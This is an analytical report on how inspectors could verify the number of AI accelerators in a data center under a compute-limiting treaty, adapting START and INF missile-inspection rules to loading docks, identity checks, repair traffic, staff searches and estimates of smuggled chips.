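START adds a way to keep the host from moving items during the count. Under the US State Department's *Inspection Protocol*, the host had to stop removing missiles, or any closed vehicle big enough to hide one, within an hour of the time set for naming the site. An escort then gave the inspectors the number and types of missiles present, a site diagram showing their locations, and a reason for any absence. Inspectors could stand at the exits, and no vehicle could leave until they had checked it or declined to.

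START allowed 24 hours for this kind of inspection, with an extension if the inspectors needed one. At a large data center with 100,000 accelerators in 12,500 servers, ten pairs of inspectors working eight hours a day would need 26 days if they spent ten minutes on each server. Few hosts could stop all deliveries and repairs for that long, so the dock would have to be working before the count began.

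Inspectors would also have to count one hall at a time and watch or seal the doors of the halls they had finished. Otherwise the host could move servers from a counted hall to an uncounted one and have them counted twice. START offers a precedent for bringing in extra staff, since it let each side send up to 15 additional monitors, for a total of 90 days, to survey a plant and set up its portal.

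### Closing the other openings

Scher and Thiergart proposed the jointly monitored portal. The measures for closing the remaining openings are inferred here from START, whose limits on the size of openings were generous because missiles are large. A server would fit through the one-meter staff doors that START allowed, and an accelerator could be thrown over a fence. The perimeter of a sealed AI facility would therefore have to be the wall of the building, or of a single hall, and inspectors would have to check air vents, roof hatches and cable ducts as well as doors.

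The host cannot lock its fire exits, but it could fit them with breakable seals, like those on unused road gates under START, as well as an alarm and a camera that the inspectors control. A broken seal shows that a door has opened, but inspectors need the camera to know what went through it.

### From the truck to the data hall

The rules for the inspectors' own equipment are the best model for checking arrivals. The United States and the Soviet Union each worried that the other's crates might contain spying devices. Under the INF memorandum, the inspecting party had to send an inventory at least ten days before a shipment arrived, listing the weight and dimensions of each pallet and the contents of each container. If the host examined the cargo at the airport, both sides sealed it afterward. At the portal they checked the seals together, and the inspectors opened every container in front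 of an escort. The inspectors could install the equipment only after both sides had compared it with the agreed description and signed a joint inventory. START kept the double seals, according to the US State Department's *Annex 7 to the Inspection Protocol*.

At a data center the roles would be reversed. The host would declare each shipment in advance, listing the model and serial number of every server and accelerator. The manufacturer, or the monitored site that sent the hardware, would send its own list directly to the inspectors so the host could not alter it. The inspectors could then compare the two lists and ask about any shipment that did not arrive on time. Avellar and Grunewald propose a similar comparison for exports, in which an auditor matches the license application with the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill and the warehouse's receiving records.

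The dock would need an outer door, an inner door, and a rule that the two are never open at once. The traffic gates at Votkinsk similarly let one road vehicle at a time into the monitored area. Inspectors would check the seals on a shipment, open it, and compare it with both lists. They would also have to open crates that supposedly held pumps or cabinets, since an accelerator fits in either.

Next they would verify each accelerator's identity. If it passed, an inspector and a host representative would both sign the entry, as both sides signed the measurements at Votkinsk, and the hardware would go through the inner door. Anything that failed would stay between the doors. The two doors and the joint signature are inferences from the missile treaties.

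The entrance is the best place for revealing tests, because new hardware holds none of the host's data. The same tests on an accelerator already in use might expose an AI model or a customer's files.

A host planning to install a new kind of server could notify the inspectors in advance and supply a few examples for them to study. Without examples, the inspectors would not know what a genuine server looked like inside. START had a similar rule for any new missile that was as large as the monitored type but did not count toward the limit on missiles in storage. The host had to give 180 days' notice before a plant shipped one, so that the two sides could agree on extra checks. Six months may be too long for the server industry, which replaces its products so often.

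### Letting hardware out

When a server leaves, inspectors would repeat the identity check on every accelerator inside it and look up each one in the records. They would need to check them all because technicians may have moved some between servers since the last check. A server that arrived with eight accelerators could leave with eight different ones or with none.

Cargo that supposedly contained no accelerators would be harder to check. START's Annex 5 let the host choose the least revealing check that settled the question, starting with measurements, and a dock could follow the same principle. But measurements would clear very little cargo, since almost any box is big enough to hold an accelerator. Inspectors would usually have to start by X-raying the box or opening it. They would also have to examine closed compartments inside a vehicle, which START treated as separate spaces to check.

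Annex 5 also contains a useful rule for cargo that routine checks let through. At plants making multiple-warhead mobile missiles, monitors could check for first-stage motors with their nozzles attached up to five times a year, using a separate size limit. Dock inspectors could likewise pick a few outgoing loads at random each month and unpack them completely, without the host knowing in advance which ones.

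A server leaving for another monitored site should travel under the seals of both sides. The inspectors would record it as in transit until the other dock confirmed its arrival. Without that status, a server could disappear on the road and each building's records would still balance.

### The balance

The bookkeeping is simpler than it was for START, which had to follow missiles across a whole country. For one building, the equation is:

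*expected stock = baseline + verified entries − verified exits*

Suppose that in the three months after the first count, 320 servers with eight accelerators each arrive and 40 such servers leave. Technicians also receive 360 loose accelerators and send out 350.

| | Accelerators |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 100,000 |
| Arriving in servers | + 2,560 |
| Arriving loose | + 360 |
| Leaving in servers | − 320 |
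| Leaving loose | − 350 |
| Expected stock | 102,250 |

If the inspectors then count 102,210 accelerators, the count is 40 short, the equivalent of five servers. Accelerators are not lost in normal handling the way liquids or powders can be, so the difference should be zero, and even a shortage of one needs an explanation. Most explanations will be innocent, such as a part on a technician's bench or a mistyped number.

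The total can also be right by accident, because one missing accelerator and one undeclared accelerator cancel out. Inspectors would therefore use item accountancy, comparing the list of identifiers in the building with the list in the records. With 102,250 identifiers on each list, a computer could find the mismatches in seconds, but collecting the identifiers in the halls would take far longer. After a first count of 26 days, neither side is likely to want a complete physical recount more than once a year.

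### When the total is right but some accelerators are false

The lists could match perfectly even if someone had replaced real accelerators with imitations carrying the same numbers. Prosecutors allege a fraud of this kind in the Supermicro case. The inspectors would therefore have to test a sample of the stock, and a larger sample would make them more likely to find any imitations.

Suppose 50 of the 102,250 accelerators are false, and the inspectors choose 1,000 at random and give each a test that never makes a mistake. Each false accelerator has about a 1 percent chance of selection. With *N* accelerators in all, *k* of them false, and *n* tests, the chance of missing every false one is approximately

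P(miss) ≈ (1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*

which comes to 0.990⁵⁰, or about 61 percent. The inspectors have about a 39 percent chance of finding at least one. For a 95 percent chance, they would need about 5,900 tests. If the test recognized an imitation only half the time, 1,000 tests would succeed about 22 percent of the time, and the number needed for 95 percent would double to about 11,900.

Choosing servers at random and testing all eight accelerators in each would save work, but it would be a poor way to detect cheating if the host had replaced whole servers. If six of about 12,800 servers held 48 false accelerators between them, testing 125 complete servers would take 1,000 tests but have only about a 6 percent chance of finding a false one, because the inspectors would have 125 chances to pick a bad server instead of nearly 1,000. Choosing individual accelerators at random avoids this problem but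 disturbs many more machines, since 5,900 choices would fall in roughly 4,900 servers.

The inspectors could instead test 1,000 accelerators a month, chosen at random each time. After six rounds, they would have about a 95 percent chance of having found at least one of the 50 imitations, provided that the imitations stayed in place. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, the 50 real accelerators would need more than seven months to reach 10²⁴ operations, the limit on training in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, so monthly testing would probably reveal the substitution first. If the host had taken 50 from each of ten buildings and combined them, the 500 accelerators would need only about 23 days. Inspectors testing 1,000 a month in each building would have about a 99 percent chance of finding an imitation in the first round, but they would have to complete that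 round within the 23 days to find it in time.

Inspectors could test every accelerator that came through the dock, since 320 servers in three months is fewer than four a day. They could then sample the stock to catch mistakes in the first count and imitations that had come in another way.

### Telling a real accelerator from an imitation

There are several ways to check an accelerator's identity, and they prove different things.

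| Method | What a pass proves | What the inspecting party learns | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Someone attached the right number | Model and serial number | Good for honest records, but labels can move to imitations |
| Weight | The box is heavy enough to hold the declared hardware | Almost nothing else | Both missile treaties provided for scales, but servers are a different problem |
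| X-ray | The parts have the right shape and density | The internal layout | CargoScan worked for missiles |
| Cryptographic identity | Something holding the right secret key replied | Identity and software version | In commercial use, but doubtful against a capable state |
| Functional test | Enough computing power is present | Speed and memory | Sound in principle, with no precedent at a missile portal |

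Labels are cheap, and inspectors need them to find an entry in the records. Both sides could add tamper-evident tape, which American inspectors carried under the INF Treaty. The tape would show whether someone had opened a server since the last check, but not whether the server was genuine when they applied the tape.

Weighing is better for ruling out what a container might hold than for confirming its contents. In INF inspections of missile bases, a container large enough to hold a banned missile counted as heavy enough if it weighed at least 97 percent as much as the missile. Inspectors weighed an object twice and averaged the results if they agreed within 2 percent. Two percent of a 130-kilogram server is 2.6 kilograms, so weighing could fail to detect the removal of a lighter part, possibly including an accelerator. A smuggler could also replace the missing weight with steel. There is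 little experience of weighing at portals, because the INF inspectors opened long vehicles instead.

An X-ray would expose a crude imitation, such as an empty case with a steel plate inside. It could also find accelerators hidden in other equipment. The image would have to be sharper than CargoScan's. Each CargoScan pixel covered 7.2 millimeters, so the processor in an H100, which is roughly 3 centimeters on a side, would have been about four pixels wide.

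Inspectors could not use X-rays to tell a working processor from a dead one of the same model, so broken accelerators would make excellent imitations. Inspectors would also need a genuine example for comparison. To provide reference readings for the INF neutron detectors, the Soviet side had to present nine canisters of each type, and the Americans chose two. Choosing at random from a larger group makes it harder for a host to supply a doctored reference.

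Cryptographic identity checks use the same signed reply to a random number as the location checks, but don't time it. In the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) says that existing processors and network chips can prove to outsiders that they are genuine and have current security updates. Aarne proposes combining these signatures with tamper-evident cameras and verifiable access controls to cover a whole data center. Aarne describes today's tools as a patchwork and calls for more research and common standards, so the complete system is still a proposal.

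Chipmakers already use such keys to track products. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* reports that Infineon, a German chipmaker, studied doing final programming in isolated secure rooms in 2020. This would have turned a $2 chip into a $5 one, so the company relied on keys installed at the factory instead. A customer can use the key to confirm the chip's origin and check that nobody has added anything to its memory.

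This is evidence that keys work in ordinary commerce, where a counterfeiter gains little from a single chip. A state trying to hide accelerators would have more money and time, and could extract a key and put it in an imitation, the risk that Scher and Thiergart emphasize for location reports. Secrets taken from a discarded chip could also, in theory, let someone imitate a processor, a manager at the test-equipment company Keysight told Semiconductor Engineering. When an accelerator leaves for destruction, inspectors should therefore add its key to a list of retired keys and treat any later signature made with that key as a sign of fraud.

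A host could also cheat without extracting a key, by having an imitation accelerator at the dock pass the random number over a network to the real one in another building and return the real one's signature. The delay might be too short to notice. To prevent this, inspectors would have to disconnect the server from every network and test it in a room that blocks radio signals.

Nvidia, an American company, decides which keys belong to genuine Nvidia accelerators. Chinese inspectors at an American data center would also have to worry that Washington had pressured the company into issuing valid keys for imitations. Examining the hardware would make the inspectors less dependent on Nvidia's records.

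A functional test does this by having the accelerator run a calculation. At the speed assumed earlier, an H100 would finish 10¹⁷ operations in about 100 seconds, while an imitation built around a chip one-hundredth as fast would take nearly three hours. The test needs the same isolation as the key check, because a distant computer could otherwise do the calculation. The dock would also need power and cooling for the servers under test.

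Speed alone does not show which accelerator did the work, so a host with one real accelerator could present it repeatedly under different labels. If the accelerator signs the result of the calculation with its key, the inspectors learn that the key and the computing power were present together. They could check the key on everything, add a functional test for all arrivals and for the monthly sample, and reserve X-rays and dismantling for a smaller random group. A host would then need an imitation that signed correctly and calculated quickly, which might have no advantage over a real accelerator.

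The host would want assurance that the test equipment was safe, since a rigged test computer could copy data or plant software. The INF negotiators addressed a similar problem with radiation detectors. The inspecting party brought three to the first examination, and the host chose one to buy and study. The other two went into storage that neither side could open alone. The inspecting party could not know which detector the host would choose, so hiding anything in any of them would have been risky.

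### Emergencies, breakdowns and disputes

A data center can catch fire or flood, and no inspection rule should delay an ambulance or keep people inside. START also made allowances for emergencies. If an aircraft made an emergency landing inside a plant, for example, the escort only had to tell the monitors immediately. If an event outside the host's control forced it to move missiles during an inspection, the ban on moving them ended, and the inspecting party could continue the inspection or cancel it without losing one of its permitted inspections.

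At a dock, the equivalent would be to let people and vehicles out and then recount whatever they could have taken. This is easier if the building is divided into separately sealed halls. After a fire alarm in a hall with 5,000 accelerators, inspectors could recount it in less than two days at the rate assumed for the baseline. They would not need to recount the other halls if the seals and cameras there were intact.

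A monitored loading dock also needs rules for equipment failures. The START equipment list in the U.S. State Department's Annex 9 included backup generators for the monitors' operations center, and the American list included devices that detected the loss of a video signal. If a camera failed at a data center, an inspector could stand at the door until someone repaired the camera. Inspectors should treat a gap in the recording as a possible exit and recount the area behind that door.

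If CargoScan could not be repaired within four hours, a missile could leave unscanned. That would be a poor rule for servers, because one truck could carry hundreds of accelerators. A better precedent is the return to manual measurement when the vehicle sensors failed. If a dock's X-ray machine broke, inspectors could open the boxes, which would slow work down but still allow them to check every shipment.

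The hardest cases arise when both sides see the same result but disagree about what it means, or when they disagree about whether the inspectors may run the test at all. The joint watch over the disputed railcar at Votkinsk in March 1990 was improvised, and it failed because nothing required the plant to keep waiting.

A dock agreement could turn that improvisation into a standing rule that disputed cargo waits in a locked room, which both sides seal and watch, until they agree. The INF treaty had a similar rule for the inspectors' own equipment. If the inspectors could not persuade the host to accept a device, both team leaders wrote down their views for their governments. The device went back to the aircraft, or into secure storage at the airport if no aircraft was available.

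The same rule also suggests what to do if the talks fail. After an agreed time in the locked room, a disputed arrival could return to its sender under seal, and a disputed departure could return to the data hall. The records would stay correct because the inspectors would not have counted the arrival as an entry or the departure as an exit. The host would gain nothing by stalling until the deadline, and sending the cargo out anyway would be a clear violation, whereas the 1990 dispute never produced such clarity.

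Inspectors could abuse the rule. At the assumed price of $300,000 each, 40 servers are worth $12 million, and a government could slow down a rival's data center by disputing every delivery. The agreement could limit the number of disputes in a year, or require the inspecting party to pay for delays when a later test showed that the hardware was what the host had declared. But under a limit, a host that knew the inspectors had used their last dispute could send a questionable load the next day.

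## Repairs, spare parts and accelerators small enough to carry

Inspectors can keep an accurate count at a loading dock only if they can check everything that crosses it. They could do this at Votkinsk because few things that left the plant were as long as a missile. It is harder at an AI data center, where failed parts have to be replaced every day and an accelerator fits in a backpack.

### From a missile stage to a card that weighs a kilogram

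In the table below, the missile's length comes from the INF Treaty, and the sizes and weights of the computing equipment are Nvidia's, rounded.

| Object | Size | Weight | What it takes to move one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage of an SS-20 | 8.58 m long | Over 20 metric tons | A railcar or a very large truck |
| Rack of 72 Blackwell accelerators | 2.2 m high, 0.6 m wide, 1.1 m deep | About 1.4 metric tons | A forklift and an ordinary truck |
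| Server with eight H100s | 90 × 48 × 36 cm | 130 kg | A lift and a van |
| One H100 plug-in card | 27 × 11 × 4 cm | About 1.2 kg | A bag |

Under START's 97 percent rule for size, inspectors looking for H100 cards could ignore anything shorter than about 26 centimeters. That would exempt phones and keys but not toolboxes, laptop bags, most parcels or any car, whereas the 14-meter limit at Votkinsk exempted most trucks.

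The 26-centimeter limit also depends on nobody taking the card apart. The processor alone is far smaller, and a well-equipped workshop might be able to move it to another board.

It would take 390 H100s to exceed the draft treaty's training limit in 30 days. They would weigh more than 6 metric tons in complete servers, but only about 470 kilograms as loose cards. The loose cards would take up less than half a cubic meter, so one van could carry them all. People carrying four cards at a time would need 98 trips.

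### Why an interruption is not a removal

The common estimate that 9 percent of accelerators fail each year comes from Meta's training of a large model on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, of which 419 were unexpected. GPU problems caused 58.7 percent of the unexpected interruptions. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* cites 148 GPU failures and 72 memory failures from the same run. Those 220 failures in 54 days equal an annual rate of about 9 percent.

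But this calculation assumes that every interruption means an accelerator has died. In most large training runs all the accelerators work in step, so a fault in one can stop the whole job even if a restart would fix that accelerator.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures from Meta. It describes a job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. Of the 678 classified interruptions, 214 came from the GPU's memory, processor or cooling. With eight GPUs to a server, the same calculation gives about 3.3 percent a year. Adding every "PCIe device" fault, a category that covers some GPU errors but also failing disks, raises this to 5.2 percent.

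The rate may be higher on larger systems. Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs, or 80 a day. The rate on the smaller job would imply about 29 a day. If the causes were the same, 80 a day would bring the estimate back to about 9 percent a year.

Many of these faults can be fixed without taking any hardware away. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 504 Nvidia B200 accelerators over 55 days and identifies ten GPU failures by error code. The remedies listed for those codes are to restart the program, reset the GPU or reboot the server, so it would be misleading to count the failures as dead accelerators, at a rate of 13 percent a year. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026), a study of repairs at Google, found that technicians can fix many failures by unplugging one part and plugging it back in.

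A machine can also fail repeatedly. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a job. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven machines.

Software causes many failures too. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 19,968 CUDA errors in three months, compared with 188 GPU memory errors and 76 cases of a GPU being unavailable. CUDA is the software that runs programs on Nvidia GPUs, but faulty hardware can cause CUDA errors as well. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) attributes 41 percent of the maintenance tickets at another ByteDance cluster to hardware and 46 percent to software.

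There is less evidence on actual removals. Operators of the Delta supercomputer in Illinois replace GPUs that repeatedly report a certain memory failure, according to *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025). *Guard* (2026) says that a server that stops working outright is usually fixed with new hardware. The operators it describes also replaced any server that needed attention three times in a week.

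The highest estimate comes from Dylan Patel, whose firm SemiAnalysis rates cloud companies. He said on a podcast in March 2026 that around 15 percent of deployed Blackwell accelerators "have to be RMA'd," meaning returned to the supplier, though he added that some only need plugging back in. His figure is for newly installed hardware and is not an annual rate.

Nvidia's warranty costs suggest a lower number. Warranty Week (2026) puts Nvidia's claims at 0.17 percent of product sales in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.90 percent in the fourth. If a replacement costs Nvidia 30 percent of the selling price, claims of 0.90 percent would cover replacing about 3 percent of units sold. This check is rough because the figure includes gaming cards, and because sales are growing quickly while some claims come from earlier, smaller batches.

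Given this evidence, 5 percent a year is a reasonable planning figure for replacements, and 9 percent is a cautious one.

### What would cross the dock each day

The table converts these rates into traffic for a building with 100,000 accelerators.

| Reason | Assumption | Accelerators a day |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs | 5% replaced a year | 14 out, 14 in |
| Repairs, cautious figure | 9% replaced a year | 25 out, 25 in |
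| Filling the building | All delivered within six months | About 550 in |
| Early returns | 15% sent back during those six months | About 80 out, 80 in |
| Upgrades | Each accelerator lasts five years | 55 out, 55 in |

Inspectors could keep up with the repairs. At ten minutes per accelerator, 25 leaving and 25 arriving would take one pair of inspectors a little over eight hours. Testing would add little to the delay, because operators already test repaired servers at length. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 2 to 2.5 hours of tests on each repaired server before it returns to work.

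Upgrades would produce more traffic than repairs and would come in batches. The Tom's Hardware article cites an unnamed Google architect's claim that data-center GPUs last only one to three years. With a three-year life, an average of about 90 GPUs would leave and 90 would arrive each day.

Traffic also depends on what technicians remove. If they send out a whole eight-accelerator server for each failed accelerator, inspectors have 112 accelerators to check on a day with 14 failures.

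Other parts would take up more of the inspectors' time. Wen and colleagues say each machine has over 100 replaceable components, including memory, cables, switches and processors. A building with 12,500 machines would have at least 1.25 million components. If technicians replaced 1 percent of them a year, about 34 parts would leave the building every day, and inspectors would have to open or X-ray most of the boxes.

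Construction is the riskiest period, because hundreds of accelerators arrive each day while temporary workers come and go. A host could reduce this risk by finishing a hall and sealing every opening except the portal before any accelerators enter.

### Searching people on the way out

Much of data-center security is meant to keep intruders out. Security Today's *Modern AI Campuses Need Layered Perimeter Security Systems* describes ground radar, thermal cameras and zoom cameras for detecting people near the fence. These sensors would help inspectors watch the perimeter, but a host could still smuggle out its own accelerators by having an employee carry them through the door.

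Some operators also search people as they leave. Microsoft says everyone who enters or leaves the server floor of its Azure data centers passes through a full-body metal detector, and only approved devices are allowed on the floor. Operators commonly destroy old disks on site because the disks may still hold customers' data. These measures show that routine searches are practical, but the guards work for the host, so under a treaty the inspecting party would need its own people at the exit.

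A metal detector creates a changing magnetic field and senses the electric currents the field produces in metal. An H100 card has a large metal heat sink, so a sensitive detector should find it, but a toolbox would also set off the alarm. An X-ray machine shows the shapes inside a bag, and a trained operator could recognize an accelerator unless other electronics hid it.

A nonlinear junction detector detects semiconductors by sending out a radio signal. Any semiconductor the signal reaches gives off a weak signal at multiples of the original frequency, even if it is in a device that is switched off. The detector could find a bare processor with little metal around it, but it would also react to phones, badges and car keys, so staff would have to leave these outside. A smuggler could block the radio signal by wrapping the processor in metal foil, but the foil might set off the metal detector.

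Test results from airports or prisons would be weak evidence of how well these machines find accelerators, because airports and prisons search for different objects and the host's staff could practice against the same equipment. Cankaya's working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, assumes continuous monitoring of everyone who enters or leaves a data center but gives no measured detection rate for searching them.

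False alarms would be frequent but manageable. If 200 people left each day and 2 percent of them set off a false alarm, guards would make four unnecessary searches a day, or about 1,460 a year. A search would usually show whether the person was carrying an accelerator.

People would also need searching on the way in, so that they could not swap broken accelerators for working ones.

### One hundred small removals

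Even a poor search can catch a smuggler who has to get past it many times. If each of 100 removals has an independent 5 percent chance of detection, inspectors would catch at least one with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4 percent. Cankaya uses the same formula for random checks in general and argues that a government cheating in secret is much easier to stop than an open attacker, because a single failure exposes it.

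But the first detection might come late. The chance of at least one detection doesn't pass 50% until the 14th removal, and on average the first detection comes at the 20th. By then 19 accelerators have left, more than the 16 H100s that the draft treaty would allow outside monitored sites. Weak screening therefore works better against a plan to remove hundreds of accelerators than against one to remove a dozen.

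The formula also fails if the host moves all 100 at once. If the inspectors check vehicles as poorly as they check people, one van carrying 100 accelerators has a 95 percent chance of getting through. To remove the advantage of combining loads, the chance of detection would have to rise with the size of the load, to 40 percent for 10 accelerators, 92 percent for 50 and 99.4 percent for 100. Inspectors could therefore accept imperfect searches of people, but they would have to open or X-ray nearly everything that left by vehicle.

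A corrupt guard violates the independence assumption in another way. If smugglers always leave during the guard's shift, 100 removals are no more likely to be detected than one. If there is a 10 percent chance that the host has found such a guard, the overall chance of detection is 0.9 × 99.4 percent, or about 89 percent, and further removals cannot raise it above 90 percent.

Assigning guards at random reduces this risk. Suppose one guard in ten is corrupt, but a computer assigns a guard to each person only when that person reaches the exit. Each removal then has a 4.5 percent chance of detection instead of 5, and the chance of catching at least one of 100 removals is still 99 percent. Cankaya also suggests using vetted guards of diverse backgrounds and having inspection team members watch one another.

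A reliable disguise would be harder to counter. Cankaya points out that a host can build a copy of the monitoring equipment and practice on it in secret until an attack works. Inspectors could respond by varying their methods without notice and physically searching a few people at random, whether or not an alarm sounds.

If guards find an accelerator in someone's bag, the host can plausibly call that person a thief, since accelerators are worth stealing. A second and third case would be harder to explain. If inspectors have a 5 percent chance of catching each removal, they would catch at least three of 100 removals about 88 percent of the time.

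### Destroying failed accelerators inside

Destroying failed accelerators before they leave the building would cut outgoing traffic. Technicians would bring each one to a room inside the perimeter, where inspectors would check its identity and watch it go through a shredder. Both sides would then sign the record, and only the fragments would leave through the dock.

Shredding would make a size limit useful again. If the shredder cut everything into pieces smaller than a processor, inspectors could pass the waste through a screen and examine anything that did not fit. The host could shred other discarded electronics in the same machine, so fewer boxes of old parts would leave by truck.

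The main drawback of shredding faulty accelerators is that nobody could repair them afterward. Patel says that operators now send some faulty accelerators back to Nvidia or its partners. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that, in a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators, waiting for outside servicing was the main limit on how quickly servers returned to work. Replacing 5,000 H100s a year at $30,000 each would cost $150 million, about 5 percent of the price of the original 100,000. The actual loss would be smaller, because some of the 5,000 would be beyond repair anyway, and a manufacturer might accept a signed destruction record in place of the returned part. But the manufacturer would lose the chance to find out why its product had failed.

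A more serious problem for the inspectors is identifying a dead accelerator. It may be unable to sign a random number or run a calculation, so the strongest identity checks at the dock would not work on it. A host could report a working accelerator as dead, shred a broken one from elsewhere under the working one's number, and keep the working one for an undeclared site. The host would still have to get the broken one in and the working one out.

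Failure statistics would not reveal the substitution. Among 100,000 accelerators, a failure rate of 9 percent a year means 4,000 more failures than a rate of 5 percent, about ten times the 390 accelerators needed for the 30-day training run. Inspectors could instead take detailed photographs and X-rays of each accelerator when it arrives, while they can still read its identity from the device itself, and later compare the images with the failed part. Small irregularities in the solder or circuit board would be hard to copy. Inspectors would need to test this method before relying on it.

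### Leaving failures in place until the hall closes

The host could also keep every failed accelerator in the building until it retires the whole hall, so that none has to leave for repair. Technicians would replace failed hardware with spares already inside and put the failed parts in a locker that both sides seal.

Many operators already keep spare servers ready. Lablup's cluster had three spares for 60 servers in use. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes four spares for 60 servers, and hardware problems almost every week. But these operators could send failed servers away for repair. In a sealed hall, the spares would have to last for the hall's whole life.

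If 5 percent of the working accelerators failed each year, about 23 percent would have failed after five years. To have 100,000 still working then, the host would have to install about 129,000 at the start, or about 160,000 if the annual failure rate were 9 percent. Cui and colleagues estimate that large systems need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity for GPU failures, but they assume that most failed GPUs return to service.

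Sealing the hall against technicians as well would waste much more capacity. Wen and colleagues say that when one component fails, the whole machine stops working. With eight accelerators in each server and an independent 5 percent annual failure rate, only about 13 percent of servers would have all eight working after five years. Technicians therefore need to enter the hall to move working accelerators between servers, and inspectors would still have to search the technicians on the way out.

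Microsoft's experiment with an underwater data center suggests that sealed hardware may fail less often. In 2018, the company sank a container of servers off Orkney, in Scotland, and left it there for two years. Six of 855 servers failed (about 0.7 percent), compared with eight of 135 (about 5.9 percent) in a similar group on land. Microsoft thought the likely reasons were the dry nitrogen in the container and the absence of people bumping into equipment.

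If a sealed AI hall could reduce a 5 percent annual failure rate by the same factor of eight, only about 3 percent of its accelerators would fail in five years, and about 78 percent of its servers would still have all eight accelerators working. A host might then manage without technicians. But AI accelerators use far more power and run hotter than the ordinary cloud servers off Orkney, and nitrogen would not prevent failures caused by heat or manufacturing defects. Microsoft has stopped building underwater data centers.

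A host that sealed a hall for five years would also be unable to install faster accelerators during that time. This would be a serious disadvantage for a company competing to build the best models, but a smaller one for a hall that runs existing models for customers. The dock would then be busy mainly when the host filled or emptied the hall, and the inspecting party could send extra staff at those times.

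## What an accurate hardware count would leave unproven

A perfect count at the dock would show inspectors how much computing the host could do, but not what the accelerators were doing. Unlike a missile, an accelerator is used where it is installed, and its results leave by cable. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s could do about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 30 days, some 260 times the training limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. Inspectors would need a different kind of evidence to learn what the accelerators computed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device on the building's network connections that records a fingerprint of all the data going in and out, for later comparison with the host's account of its work. The device needs a guarded building with no hidden cables,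 so a monitored perimeter would still be useful.

### Hardware that never reaches a monitored dock

The count also covers only declared buildings. It can miss accelerators if their owner bought them before monitoring began and left them off the first declaration, if smugglers take them on the way from the factory, or if the host sends them to an undeclared site.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the existing world stock at 20.2 million AI chips, using data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. (The unit is probably the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one H100, because Epoch AI uses it for its ownership totals.) Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to a company, but it has located the buildings for only 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted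 for. That figure is a judgment, and an error in the data can be just as large. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected a mistake about Oracle's chips that had added around a million H100-equivalents to its category for other owners.

The earlier monitoring starts, the less existing hardware inspectors have to locate. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that continued, the total stock would grow at roughly the same rate, so a one-year delay would leave inspectors with about 2.5 times as much hardware to locate at the start. Two years after monitoring began, hardware that predated it would make up only about 16 percent of the total, though a host could still be using what it had hidden.

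Lawful purchases leave records that inspectors could ask for. According to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, the United States approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Smuggled chips have false records or none. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

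That estimate averages two others. One starts from indictments and news investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases to reach 530,000. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by what each is thought to sell, and gives 700,000. The biggest unknown is how much smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumes about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. If every allegation were true, the total would be about 375,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and about 3 million at 10 percent.

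Other estimates overlap with this range, but they are not independent of it. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. It also estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI based its seller estimate partly on that work, and the newsletter ChinaTalk started from the same figure to reach its estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025.

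The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a higher figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s by dividing by the chips' rated power. But SemiAnalysis has not published a chip count, and if its figure includes power for cooling and the rest of the server, the number of chips would be lower. At 1.2 kilowatts for each H100 and everything that supports it, 1.5 gigawatts would power 1.25 million H100s, which is within Epoch AI's range.

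Trade statistics offer a partial check on smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the $300,000 per server assumed earlier, the gap would equal about 85,000 accelerators. Countries' trade figures also disagree for innocent reasons, so the gap is a sign of smuggling but can't establish how much occurred.

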